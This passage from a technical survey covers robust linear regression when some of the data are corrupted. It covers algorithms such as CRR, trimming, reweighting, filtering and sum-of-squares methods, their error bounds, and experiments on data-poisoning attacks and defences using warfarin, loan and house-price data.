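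2. Compute the residuals of the original responses, and take the $k$ largest in absolute value as the new estimated corruptions, with zero for every other case.

Unlike the L1 penalty, CRR removes the whole residual of a suspected case. At a fixed point of CRR, each corrected response lies exactly on the fit and has no effect on the coefficients, as if the case had been deleted. CRR therefore has the same fixed points as trimming with $k$ discarded cases. CRR uses the same inputs at every step, so it can reuse most of the least-squares calculation and run faster than trimming. In experiments with 1,000 inputs, it was up to 5 times faster than TORRENT and up to 20 times faster than the L1 method.

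The proof has two stages. In the first, the error falls to order $\sigma$, which is all that the original TORRENT guarantee established. In the second, each round reduces the error by a constant factor, apart from an added term that shrinks as the sample size grows. The final error is of order $\sigma\sqrt{(p/n)\log(np)}$.

The theorem allows corruption of only one response in 20,000, and its constants are large. One lemma in the proof adds $110\,\sigma\sqrt{p/n}\,\log^2n$ per round, which is 66σ for ten inputs and a million cases. The theorem therefore establishes the rate but gives no useful bound at ordinary sample sizes. In simulations, Bhatia and colleagues found that CRR tolerated far more corruption, and that its error fell with the sample size roughly as the theory predicts. The simulated corruptions were all positive, between 10 and 20, but they affected randomly chosen responses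 and the inputs had mean zero, so their effects on the fit tended to cancel.

Later work removed most of the limit on the corrupted fraction, and the 2019 version of trimming with an adaptive cutoff allows that fraction to approach 1. According to Norman and colleagues, Pesme and Flammarion (2020) achieved the same dependence on $n$ and ε with a single pass through the data, using gradient steps on the absolute loss. D'Orsi and colleagues (2021) achieved it for Huber regression without assuming Gaussian inputs, but they required the noise and corruption together to be symmetric about zero. Norman and colleagues required neither Gaussian inputs nor this symmetry when the inputs are bounded or sub-Gaussian.

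### The cost of efficient computation without noise

When honest responses contain no noise, a small share of them should be enough to recover the true coefficients. These coefficients fit every honest case exactly, so a search over all subsets could find them once the sample contains somewhat more than $p$ honest cases. If a share $\alpha=1-\varepsilon$ of responses is honest, that requires a sample of order $p/\alpha$. The known efficient methods need a sample of order $p/\alpha^2$, which is 100 times as large when 1% of responses are honest.

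*Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination* (2025) gives evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid the $1/\alpha^2$ dependence. For Gaussian inputs, it proves that any efficient statistical-query algorithm needs the equivalent of about $\sqrt p/\alpha^2$ cases, up to logarithmic factors. This exceeds $p/\alpha$ only when $\alpha$ is below $1/\sqrt p$, so with 100 inputs it establishes a gap between efficient and computationally unrestricted methods only if fewer than 10% of the responses are uncorrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues contrast this gap, which is at most quadratic, with the much larger one they found when corruptions may depend on the inputs.

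### Where every convex loss fails

The guarantees for Huber and median regression with corruptions that depend on the inputs assume that no small group of cases carries much of the variation in any direction. Chen and colleagues prove that without such a condition every convex loss can fail badly, even against a random-location adversary. For a suitable distribution of inputs, the mean squared prediction error is at least of order

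$$\varepsilon^3R\sigma ,$$

where $R$ now denotes the range of the predictions. If $R$ is much larger than σ, this is far above the $\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$ that is unavoidable in their setting.

Their construction needs only one input. Suppose it equals 1 in nearly every case and −1,000 in one case per 100,000. The true slope is 0 and the noise level is 1. The adversary controls a random 10% of the responses. It leaves those with input −1,000 alone and changes those with input 1 to 1,001.

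The pull of a convex loss never decreases as the residual grows, so a false response of 1,001 pulls at least as hard as any honest response at the rare input, as long as the slope stays between −1 and 1. The false responses make up 10% of the data and have an input of size 1, for a total weight of 0.1. The rare cases have a total weight of only $1{,}000/100{,}000 = 0.01$, so the false responses outweigh them even though the rare cases are almost perfect evidence about the slope.

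Median regression gives a slope of 0.126 here. That error is small for most cases, but it makes predictions at the rare input wrong by 126 times the noise level. The root-mean-square prediction error over all cases is 0.42σ, and it rises to 12.6σ if the rare input is a thousand times larger and a thousand times rarer. Least squares does worse, with a slope of 9.1 in the original example.

### Reweighting under a covariance constraint

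Chen and colleagues' method resembles trimming, but it limits how much information it can discard in each direction. It gives every case a weight $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and alternates between two steps.

1. For the current coefficients, choose the weights that minimise $\sum_i a_ir_i^2$, subject to two limits. The total weight removed is at most about $\varepsilon n$, and

$$\frac1n\sum_i(1-a_i)\,x_ix_i^\top \preceq \varepsilon\,\hat\Sigma + \text{a small slack} .$$

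2. For those weights, fit weighted least squares, with a limit on the length of β.

The symbol ⪯ means that the inequality holds in every direction, so the algorithm can remove only about a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs' variation along any direction. The honest cases satisfy this constraint because the corruptions fall at random, so the honest cases retain about a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the variation in every direction. The first step is a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex problem.

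In the restaurant example, suppose hackers take over 100 of the 1,000 accounts at random, and 5 of those accounts rated Ethiopian restaurants. The 45 honest ratings of these restaurants are two stars above average, the 5 false ones are exactly average, and the false ratings of other restaurants are far off. An analyst trims 150 cases to be safe, starting from a coefficient of 0 for Ethiopian restaurants. All 45 honest ratings have large residuals, so trimming discards them and keeps the 5 false ones, which leaves the coefficient at 0.

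With the constraint, the analyst can remove a total weight of at most 7.5 from the 50 Ethiopian ratings. The first round removes weight from honest ratings, but a total weight of 37.5 remains on them, and the coefficient rises to about 1.76. The 5 false ratings now fit worst, so the second round removes them and the coefficient reaches 2.

The proof follows the one for trimming, but doesn't need resilience of the inputs. Suppose that the noise never exceeds σ in size, and ignore terms that vanish as the sample grows. The corrupted cases carry a share ε of the variation in direction $u$ because they are random, and the removed weight carries at most a share ε because of the constraint. The honest cases that remain therefore contribute at least $(1-2\varepsilon)d^2$. The noise in the removed honest cases contributes at most $\varepsilon\sigma d$ by Cauchy-Schwarz. The false responses contribute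 at most

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}a_ir_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(x_i^\top u)^2} \;\le\; \sqrt\varepsilon\,(\sigma+d)\cdot\sqrt\varepsilon\,d .$$

The swapping argument from the trimming proof limits the first factor, because the weights are optimal. Collecting the terms gives

$$d \le \frac{2\varepsilon\sigma}{1-3\varepsilon} .$$

At ε = 0.1 this is 0.29σ, regardless of the range of the predictions. For sub-Gaussian noise, Chen and colleagues' bound has an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$.

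The denominator reaches zero at ε = 1/3, where the method can fail. Suppose there is no noise and a third of the responses follow a false slope exactly. At the slope halfway between the true and false ones, the size of each residual depends only on the input, so weights that keep all the corrupted responses and half of the uncorrupted ones are optimal. Least squares with those weights returns the halfway slope, so the method can get stuck there. For corruption between 1/3 and 1/2, Chen and colleagues avoid this problem with a sum-of-squares relaxation, which requires more computation.

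The range $R$ does not appear in the limit, but it affects how fast the error approaches that limit. One term in the guarantee is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}R\,(\log p/n)^{1/4}$. With $R=100\sigma$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, ten inputs and a million cases, this term is about $2.2\sigma$, ignoring constant factors, and reducing it to $0.1\sigma$ takes over 200,000 times as many cases. Chen and colleagues show that a term of this kind is necessary when there are as many inputs as cases, but it may overstate the error for ten inputs.

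The constraint also depends on the corruptions falling at random. If the fraud ring wrote all 50 Ethiopian ratings, the algorithm would have to keep most of them.

### Weighting by uncertainty in linear bandits

In each round of a linear bandit, the algorithm chooses one of several actions, each with its own input $x$, and sees a reward only for that action, so its choices influence which data it gets. For example, an advertising system chooses which advert to show and learns whether the visitor clicks. Chen and colleagues mention click fraud by malware as a source of corrupted rewards. The regret is the total reward lost over $T$ rounds by not always choosing the best action, measured by uncorrupted rewards.

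Chen and colleagues extend their method to this setting when each round is corrupted with probability $\varepsilon$. With $K$ actions, the regret per round approaches at most order $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{K\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, again regardless of the range. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the adversary corrupt any rounds but limits the total size of the corruptions, $\sum_t|b_t|$, to $C$.

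Their algorithm fits a weighted ridge regression. Suppose that every input has length at most 1 and the ridge penalty is 1, and let

$$\Lambda_t = I+\sum_{s<t}w_sx_sx_s^\top , \qquad u_t = \sqrt{x_t^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}x_t} .$$

The number $u_t$ measures how uncertain the prediction at $x_t$ is, given the earlier rounds. It is large when the algorithm has rarely tried similar inputs, which is also when one false reward can do the most damage. The algorithm therefore sets the weight to

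$$w_t = \min\Big(1,\frac{\alpha}{u_t}\Big)$$

for some threshold α, so that $w_tu_t$ never exceeds α.

Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to each past round bounds the shift in the prediction at any input $x$:

$$\Big|x^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\sum_{s<t}w_sb_sx_s\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{x^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}x}\;\sum_{s<t}|b_s|\,w_s\sqrt{x_s^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}x_s} \;\le\; \alpha C\,\sqrt{x^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}x} .$$

The last step holds because more data never increases uncertainty, so $x_s^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}x_s\le u_s^2$. Without weights, the only general bound on $u_s$ is 1, so the factor in front of the square root would be $C$ instead of $\alpha C$.

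With σ = 1 and logarithms ignored, ordinary noise causes a prediction error of order $\sqrt p$ times the same square root. Choosing $\alpha=\sqrt p/C$ makes the effect of the corruption no larger than the effect of the noise. The algorithm adds this margin of error to each predicted reward and picks the action with the highest total, so the regret in a round is at most of order $\sqrt p\,u_t$.

It remains to add up the uncertainties. A standard result says that $\sum_tw_tu_t^2$ is at most of order $p$, up to a logarithm. Over the rounds with full weight, Cauchy-Schwarz gives $\sum u_t\le\sqrt{T\sum u_t^2}$, which is of order $\sqrt{pT}$. In the other rounds $w_tu_t=\alpha$, so $u_t=w_tu_t^2/\alpha$, and these add up to at most order $p/\alpha=\sqrt p\,C$. Multiplying both by $\sqrt p$ gives a total regret of order

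$$p\sqrt T+pC .$$

The unweighted method has a bound of $p\sqrt T+C\sqrt{pT}$. With ten inputs, a million rounds and $C=1{,}000$, the weighted bound is about 20,000 and the unweighted one is over 3 million. If the regret in each round is at most 1, the total can't exceed 1 million anyway, so the unweighted bound is uninformative.

The $pC$ term is unavoidable up to logarithmic factors. Suppose there are $p$ unrelated actions, one with reward 1 and the rest with reward 0. The adversary reduces the good action's reward to 0 the first $C$ times the algorithm chooses it. Until then every action returns 0, so finding the good one takes on the order of $pC$ rounds.

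*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits and Markov Decision Processes* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) extends the weights to nonlinear models and to problems in which an action also affects later rounds. For bandits, it too gives a bound in which a corruption term is added to the regret without corruption instead of multiplying it.

Setting the threshold $\alpha=\sqrt p/C$ requires knowing a limit on $C$. If no limit is known, He and colleagues set the threshold as if $C$ were $\sqrt T$. This keeps regret on clean data at order $p\sqrt T$ and protects against total corruption up to $\sqrt T$, which is 1,000 for a million rounds.

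No algorithm can have low regret on clean data and also tolerate much more corruption than that regret. Suppose an algorithm's regret on clean data is at most $G$, and the second of two actions is worse by 1. The algorithm then chooses the second action at most $G$ times. Now suppose the second action is better by 1, but an adversary lowers its reward by 2 each time the algorithm chooses it. The algorithm receives the same data as before, so it still chooses the first action in nearly every round and loses 1 each time, while the total corruption is at most $2G$.

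## When the adversary can change inputs too

If an adversary can change inputs as well as responses, the guarantees for trimming, median regression and Huber regression no longer hold. For Gaussian inputs, maximising Gao's regression depth still achieves an error of order σε, but this is infeasible when p is large. Fast methods must first limit the damage from false inputs, which requires some knowledge of how the clean inputs vary.

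### The step that fails

The proofs for trimming and Huber regression use Cauchy-Schwarz to bound the pull of the corrupted cases along the coefficient error $u$:

$$\Big|\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} r_i\,(x_i^\top u)\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S} r_i^2}\;\cdot\;\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i\in S}(x_i^\top u)^2} .$$

Trimming and the Huber loss limit only the first factor. The bound on the second factor relied on clean inputs, and an adversary who chooses the inputs in $S$ can make it arbitrarily large.

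In the five-case example (inputs −2 to 2, true slope 2), suppose the adversary changes only the last input, from 2 to 100. The least-squares slope falls from 2 to 0.04. The altered case has a leverage of 0.9994 and a residual of only −0.12, while the unaltered case at −2 has a residual of −3.92. Trimming the case with the largest residual in absolute value therefore discards the unaltered case at −2 and keeps the altered one. Clipping the responses to a known range would not help either, since the adversary did not change them.

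### Median regression can be wrong by any amount

Diakonikolas and colleagues give an example for median regression. The true slope is 0, the noise level is 1 and the input is a standard Gaussian variable. The adversary replaces a fraction ε of the cases with copies of a single point, which has input $x_0$ and response $\beta_0x_0$. In a large sample, median regression then minimises

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}|y-\beta x| + \varepsilon x_0\,|\beta_0-\beta| .$$

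A small change in β changes the first term by at most $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}|x| \approx 0.80(1-\varepsilon)$ times that amount, and the second by $\varepsilon x_0$ times that amount. Once $x_0$ exceeds $0.80(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, moving β away from $\beta_0$ raises the second term by more than the first can fall, so the fitted slope is exactly $\beta_0$, which can be any number. At 10% corruption, an input of 7.2 is enough. With clean inputs, the same method had an error of at most 0.60σ.

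A single false case can determine the fit if the absolute value of its input exceeds the sum of the absolute values of all the other inputs. For 1,000 standard Gaussian inputs, that sum is about 800. Pensia and colleagues note that the Huber loss has the same weakness.

### One false case with a hidden effect

Some adversaries want to leave ordinary predictions intact and plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a single false case to the training data can implant a backdoor in ridge regression with high probability. The false case lies in a direction in which the clean inputs have only small components, so the clean cases do little to counteract what the fit learns there. Adding a trigger along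 that direction to a later input moves the prediction to a value the adversary chose.

The adversary doesn't need to see any of the training data. The proof assumes that every clean input lies within a known distance of the origin and that predictions stay within a known range. The adversary must also know the number of cases and the ridge penalty, and be able to query the trained model. With many inputs, a random direction usually works because it is nearly perpendicular to most fixed vectors.

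In general, the false input must be longer when there are more clean cases, so it may be conspicuous. Peinemann and colleagues do not claim that their attack escapes outlier checks. The required length does not depend on the sample size if the clean inputs are always zero in some direction, like a pixel that is black in every image. The poisoned fit then makes the same predictions on clean inputs as an unpoisoned one, so the change has zero prediction norm and a bound in that norm cannot rule out this kind of backdoor.

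### Filtering the inputs

Pensia and colleagues propose removing suspicious inputs first and then running a method that tolerates false responses. When the clean inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, the filter works as follows.

1. Find the direction $v$ in which the remaining inputs vary most.
2. If the variance along $v$ is close to 1, stop.
3. Otherwise remove some cases at random, favouring those with large $(v^\top x_i)^2$, and return to step 1.

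Honest cases contribute a variance of about 1, so any large excess must come from false ones. If 1% of the cases have a false input of 80, the variance is about 65, and the false cases account for 98% of it. Nearly every case the filter removes is then false.

False inputs can survive only if they barely raise the variance, and this restores the missing bound. For Gaussian inputs, the filter can bring the variance in every direction down to at most $1+c\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$, for some constant $c$. By resilience, the honest cases that remain contribute at least $1-c\,\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$. Subtracting one from the other gives

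$$\frac1n\sum_{\text{false, kept}}(v^\top x_i)^2 \;\le\; 2c\,\varepsilon\log\tfrac1\varepsilon ,$$

which is the same order as for clean inputs. Huber regression on the filtered data therefore keeps its earlier rate of $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$. If the inputs have only k bounded moments, for some k of at least 4, the error is of order $\sigma\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$, and a sample of order $p\log p$ is enough. (The algorithm also subtracts cases from one another in pairs before filtering, which makes the noise symmetric about zero.)

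Unusual inputs do little harm unless they are paired with responses that don't follow the linear model. For example, an adversary might change the settings of an experiment while the instruments correctly record both the settings and the results. If the adversary cannot see the noise and ε is below some constant, the error after filtering doesn't depend on ε.

### Why the filter needs the covariance

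The subtraction works only if the analyst knows what the variance should be. If the covariance is known but isn't the identity, the analyst can rescale the inputs to make it the identity. But if the analyst knows only that the variance in each direction lies between 1/2 and 2, and the honest variance is 1/2, false cases can add 3/2 to it while keeping the total within the range the filter must accept. The second factor in Cauchy-Schwarz is then bounded only by a constant, and the guarantee weakens to order $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$. At 1% corruption, ignoring constants, this is 0.1σ instead of 0.02σ.

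The analyst could compute the covariance from the data if the inputs were clean, but false inputs distort that estimate. The standard efficient methods for estimating a covariance from corrupted data need a sample of order $p^2$ instead of $p$. Pensia and colleagues cite a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms which suggests that any efficient algorithm needs about $p^2$ cases (a million for 1,000 inputs) to get an error well below $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ when the covariance is unknown.

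### Moment conditions in place of a filter

Another approach leaves the inputs unfiltered and searches all subsets of $(1-\varepsilon)n$ cases for the one with the best least-squares fit. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) shows why that subset can be trusted even if it contains false cases.

Let $d$ be the prediction norm of the coefficient error. In a large sample, the fitted coefficients have a mean squared error of $\sigma^2+d^2$ on the original clean data. Some of those clean cases are in the winning subset. The others, at most $2\varepsilon n$ of them, form a set $D$. The winning subset fits at least as well as the honest cases do with the true coefficients, so its clean members contribute at most about $\sigma^2$. Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to $D$ gives

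$$\sigma^2+d^2 \;\le\; \sigma^2 + \sqrt{2\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_i(\xi_i+x_i^\top u)^4} \;\le\; \sigma^2 + c\sqrt\varepsilon\,(\sigma^2+d^2) ,$$

where the sum runs over all the original clean cases and the last step assumes bounded fourth moments for the inputs and the noise. So $d$ is at most of order $\sigma\varepsilon^{1/4}$.

The false inputs don't appear in this bound, because we apply Cauchy-Schwarz to the clean cases missing from the subset, not to the false cases in it. The analyst doesn't need to know the covariance, because rescaling the inputs doesn't affect the moment condition.

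Some such condition is necessary. Bakshi and Prasad prove that bounding the input's variance is not enough, even without noise. A counterexample is the earlier design in which only a small share of the cases provides any evidence about the slope, rescaled so that the input has variance 1.

Trying every subset takes exponential time, so Klivans and colleagues express the search as a system of polynomial equations. Each case has a weight $w_i$ with $w_i^2=w_i$, which forces it to be 0 or 1, and the unknowns include a reconstructed clean data set that must agree with the recorded one wherever $w_i=1$. Solving such systems exactly is NP-hard in general, so they use a sum-of-squares relaxation, a semidefinite program whose output behaves like an average over solutions. The output is guaranteed to satisfy an inequality only if the inequality can be proved by writing the difference between its two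 sides in terms of squares of low-degree polynomials. Cauchy-Schwarz can be proved this way, since it follows from expanding a square. The moment condition must have such a proof too, and it does for Gaussian inputs and many other common distributions. The argument then also holds for the relaxation, which runs in polynomial time.

A sum of squares is flat near its minimum, so two fits with nearly equal sums can have quite different coefficients. Bakshi and Prasad improved the error rate by adding constraints that require the residuals to be uncorrelated with the inputs on the reconstructed data, as least-squares residuals always are. With these constraints, they can write the coefficient error directly as an average of residuals times inputs over the cases where two data sets differ. Hölder's inequality bounds that average by $\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ times a $k$-th moment of the product. If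 the noise is independent of the inputs, the moment splits into one for the noise and one for the inputs. Otherwise, splitting it requires another use of Cauchy-Schwarz, which worsens the exponent.

| Guarantee with k bounded moments | Error in prediction norm | k = 4, ε = 1%, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and colleagues | $\sigma\varepsilon^{1/2-1/k}$ | 0.32σ |
| Bakshi and Prasad, noise may depend on inputs | $\sigma\varepsilon^{1-2/k}$ | 0.10σ |
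| Bakshi and Prasad, independent noise | $\sigma\varepsilon^{1-1/k}$ | 0.03σ |

Lower bounds match both of Bakshi and Prasad's rates. Their method is mainly of theoretical interest, because its running time is the sample size raised to a power that grows with k.

### Fewer cases and faster algorithms

For Gaussian inputs with an unknown covariance, a 2019 method by Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart achieves an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in polynomial time, but it needs about $p^2/\varepsilon^2$ cases. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (Adil, Błasiok and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that reduces the dependence on p to roughly linear. Up to logarithms, it needs $p/\varepsilon^4$ cases and takes time $np\sqrt\kappa/\varepsilon$, where κ is the condition number of the covariance. For fixed κ and ε, this running time is close to the time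 it takes to read the data. With 10,000 inputs and 10% corruption, the 2019 method needs about 10 billion cases and the 2026 algorithm about 100 million, ignoring constants.

The algorithm avoids estimating the covariance, so it cannot rescale the inputs to vary equally in all directions. As a result, its error is larger, of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$, and its guarantee holds only when $\varepsilon\kappa$ is below some constant. Median regression on clean inputs doesn't have this dependence on $\kappa$, because rescaling the inputs doesn't change its predictions.

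Both limitations may be inherent. Adil and colleagues prove that an efficient statistical-query algorithm with a much smaller error than $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$ must use at least one query that takes on the order of $p^2$ cases to answer, though the bound is informative only if ε is at least of order $1/\log p$. They also consider what happens when $\varepsilon\kappa$ is large. Their evidence, from tests based on low-degree polynomials, suggests that an efficient algorithm then needs about

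$$\min\big(p\,\varepsilon^2\kappa^2,\;\varepsilon^2p^2\big)$$

cases to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero. With 10,000 inputs, ε = 0.1 and κ = 100, this is a million cases. For κ below $\sqrt p$, nobody knows an efficient algorithm that succeeds with so few.

### When single entries are false

All of these methods treat a case as either entirely clean or corrupted, but a faulty sensor often corrupts only one entry in a case. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) let an adversary alter a fraction η of the entries in each column in *Linear Regression under Missing or Corrupted Coordinates*. With 100 inputs and η = 0.1%, up to about 10% of the cases can contain a corrupted entry.

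For independent Gaussian inputs with variance 1, the best possible error is, up to constants, the smallest of three:

- A method for wholly false cases, with $\varepsilon=\eta p$, has an error of order $\eta p\,\sigma$, provided that ηp is below about 1/2.
- Estimating each coefficient separately, from a robust average of the response times that input, has an error of order $\eta\sqrt p\,\sqrt{\|\beta^*\|_2^2+\sigma^2}$.
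- Setting every coefficient to zero has an error of $\|\beta^*\|_2$.

In the example with 100 inputs, the first error is 0.1σ. The second is 0.03σ if the true coefficient vector has length 3σ, but σ if it has length 100σ.

The error can thus depend on the size of the true coefficients, which it doesn't when the adversary corrupts whole cases. In that setting, an analyst can subtract a first fit from the responses and estimate the small coefficients that remain. When individual entries are false, one bad input spoils the prediction for its case, so the subtraction can raise the share of false responses from η to ηp. The lower bounds show that no other technique removes the dependence on coefficient size. Once η exceeds $7/\sqrt p$, which is 7% for 10,000 inputs, no method beats setting every coefficient to zero by more than a constant factor.

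These lower bounds hold even if the adversary only deletes entries and leaves every response intact, so knowing which entries are unreliable does not, in general, help by more than a constant factor.

### When some sources are more reliable than others

An analyst may know that some cases are more likely to be false than others. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, suppose that case $i$ is false with a known probability $\lambda_i$, and that a false case can have any input and response. Their estimator discards every case whose probability exceeds a threshold $t$ and maximises regression depth on the other $N(t)$. For Gaussian inputs, the best threshold gives a squared error of order

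$$\sigma^2\,\min_t\Big(\frac{p}{N(t)}+t^2\Big) .$$

Suppose a review site has 10,000 ratings from verified customers, of which 1% are false, and 990,000 from anonymous accounts, of which 20% are false. Ignoring constants, a regression with ten coefficients has an error of about 0.03σ when fit to the verified ratings alone and 0.2σ when fit to all million. The analyst therefore does better by discarding the anonymous ratings, which are 99% of the data.

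The probabilities need only be right to within a constant factor. Discarding may not be optimal when there are many inputs, because the lower bound on the squared error is smaller than the guarantee by a factor of $\sqrt p$. Chaudhuri and colleagues also propose giving less reliable cases smaller weights instead of dropping them, which has the same guarantee and was more accurate in some of their simulations.

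## Poisoning attacks and defences tested on data

Experiments test particular attacks on particular data, so they can show that a defence fails but cannot prove that it is safe against the worst possible adversary, as a theorem can. In most published experiments on regression, the adversary alters inputs as well as responses, so theorems that assume clean inputs do not apply.

### Warfarin doses, loans and house prices

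Jagielski and colleagues ran the first systematic poisoning experiments on linear regression in 2018. They used three public data sets, which record patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, interest rates on Lending Club loans, and sale prices of houses. With every category coded as a separate input, the regressions have 167, 89 and 275 inputs respectively. They drew 1,400 records from each data set and trained on a third of them, so the house-price regression had fewer than two clean records per coefficient.

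Their adversary adds false cases that make up 4% to 20% of the training data. It chooses both inputs and responses, but must stay within the range of the clean data, which they scaled to run from 0 to 1. The strongest version knows the training data and the learning method. An adversary that had only a similar data set usually did about as much damage.

In the worst case, the mean squared error rose to 155.7 times its clean value. If the clean error is all noise, this rise corresponds to a shift of about 12σ. The attacks did relatively less damage to the loan regression, which fits poorly even without tampering.

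Jagielski and colleagues converted the errors on the health data into doses. The table gives the results at 20% poisoning for ridge regression and for LASSO, which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

| Share of patients | Minimum change in predicted dose, ridge | Minimum change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
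| 10% | 460% | 359% |

Unless the model predicts a negative dose, half of the patients would be told to take more than twice as much as before, because a dose cannot fall by more than 100%. With 8% poisoning, the predicted dose still changed by 75% for half of the patients.

TRIM, their version of trimming, kept the mean squared error within 1% of the clean model's for both ridge and LASSO. On the house prices with LASSO, its error was 6% lower than the clean model's. Huber regression did much worse. On the house prices, the attack multiplied ridge regression's error by 60, and switching to Huber regression multiplied it by a further 3.3. The Huber loss does not limit the influence of the inputs, which this adversary chooses.

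The experiment favoured TRIM in two ways. Jagielski and colleagues gave it the exact number of false cases, and they designed the attack to damage an undefended regression, not to get past TRIM.

### False responses with genuine inputs

Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, studied a weaker adversary, who knows neither the training data nor the type of model. This adversary has a smaller data set from the same source and adds cases that pair genuine inputs with false responses within the permitted range. Because the inputs are genuine, the bounds for clean inputs apply to this attack with little change.

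They returned to the warfarin data, to which 59 contributors each supplied 1.7% of the cases on average. An adversary who adds 2% false cases therefore needs about as much access as one ordinary contributor. The table gives the average absolute error in the weekly dose, and the change in the number of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the correct one.

| Method | Error, clean data | Error, 2% poisoned | Patients with an acceptable dose |
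|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 22% fewer |
| LASSO | 8.49 | 11.20 | 22% fewer |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 11% fewer |
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 1% more |

The Huber regression fit hardly changed, although the method had failed badly against Jagielski and colleagues' attack. The poisoned share was smaller here, but the inputs were also genuine, and the false responses were far enough from the fit for the Huber loss to limit their influence.

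Across 26 data sets, adding 4% false cases doubled the mean squared error of most methods. Müller and colleagues report a typical error of about 0.003 before poisoning, with responses scaled to run from 0 to 1. The noise level σ is therefore at most 0.055, and the corruption cap of 1 is about 18σ. Doubling the error requires a shift of about 0.055 in prediction norm. With Gaussian inputs, the worst possible shift at this cap and 4% corruption would be 0.097. By this rough comparison, the attack caused over half of the worst possible shift without access to the training data.

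Müller and colleagues also tested how TRIM depends on the assumed fraction of false cases. With 4% of the data poisoned, an assumed fraction of 2% left false cases in the fit, and one of 10% discarded useful clean cases. Their defence, iTrim, runs TRIM with a series of assumed fractions and records the error on the cases that remain. This error falls steeply while TRIM is still discarding false cases, and iTrim stops where it levels off. On the warfarin data, iTrim brought every method's error back to between 0.98 and 1.03 times its clean value.

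iTrim needs a visible bend in this curve. The bend was sharp here because the false responses had very large residuals. False responses with residuals no larger than the noise would produce no such bend.

### Searching for an entirely clean group

Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, tried a different way of finding clean cases. Their adversary again alters both inputs and responses and controls 4% to 20% of the data. They used the three data sets of Jagielski and colleagues and a fourth on bicycle hire, where their new attack raised the error to as much as four times the level the earlier attack reached.

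Their defence, Proda, draws many small groups of cases at random and fits a regression to each. For each fit, it takes the cases with the smallest errors, as many as it believes to be clean, and refits to those. It returns the refit with the lowest mean squared error. A group of $g$ cases is entirely clean with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^g$, so the chance that all groups contain a false case falls below $10^{-5}$ once the number of groups reaches

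$$\frac{\log 10^{-5}}{\log\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^g\big)} .$$

At 20% poisoning, Proda needs 38 groups if each has 6 cases, or about 806,000 if each has 50. Each group needs more cases than there are inputs, so the full house-price regression, with 275 inputs, would require more than $10^{27}$ groups. Wen and colleagues tested Proda with only three to eight inputs.

The next table gives mean squared errors for LASSO when 20% of the data are poisoned. Proda requires an estimate of the poisoned share, and the last two columns give its errors when that estimate is too low and when it is correct.

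| Data | Clean | No defence | Proda, assuming 10% | Proda, assuming 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices | 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| Loans | 0.038 | 0.094 | 0.069 | 0.028 |
| Warfarin | 0.036 | 0.14 | 0.104 | 0.003 |
| Bicycle hire | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.068 | about $10^{-19}$ |

Underestimating the share removes most of the benefit, which agrees with the theory of trimming. The last column looks better than it is because Wen and colleagues measure the error on the cases that the defence keeps, and any method that keeps the best-fitting cases will have a low error on them. An error of $10^{-19}$ means that the kept cases lie exactly on the fitted surface, but it does not measure how well the model predicts new cases.

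### Poisoned cases that resemble clean ones

In these experiments the adversary tries only to do as much damage as possible. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* that a real adversary also wants to avoid detection, since an analyst who discovers the poisoning may throw away the whole data set. Their adversary therefore balances damage against a penalty for cases that stand out from the clean fit. Most of their tests give damage a weight of 1, 0.3 or 0.1, where a weight of 1 means that the adversary ignores the penalty.

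Carnerero-Cano and colleagues assume an adversary that knows the training data and the model, but not the defence. It controls up to 45% of the data, far more than in earlier work. They justify this figure by noting that sensors often come from a few suppliers, so a flaw in one device may give access to many. Like most earlier adversaries, theirs alters inputs as well as responses.

| Experiments | Data sets | Poisoned share | False inputs? |
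|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 3 | 4–20% | Yes |
| Müller and colleagues | 26 | 2–10% | No |
| Wen and colleagues | 4 | 4–20% | Yes |
| Carnerero-Cano and colleagues | 4 | up to 45% | Yes |

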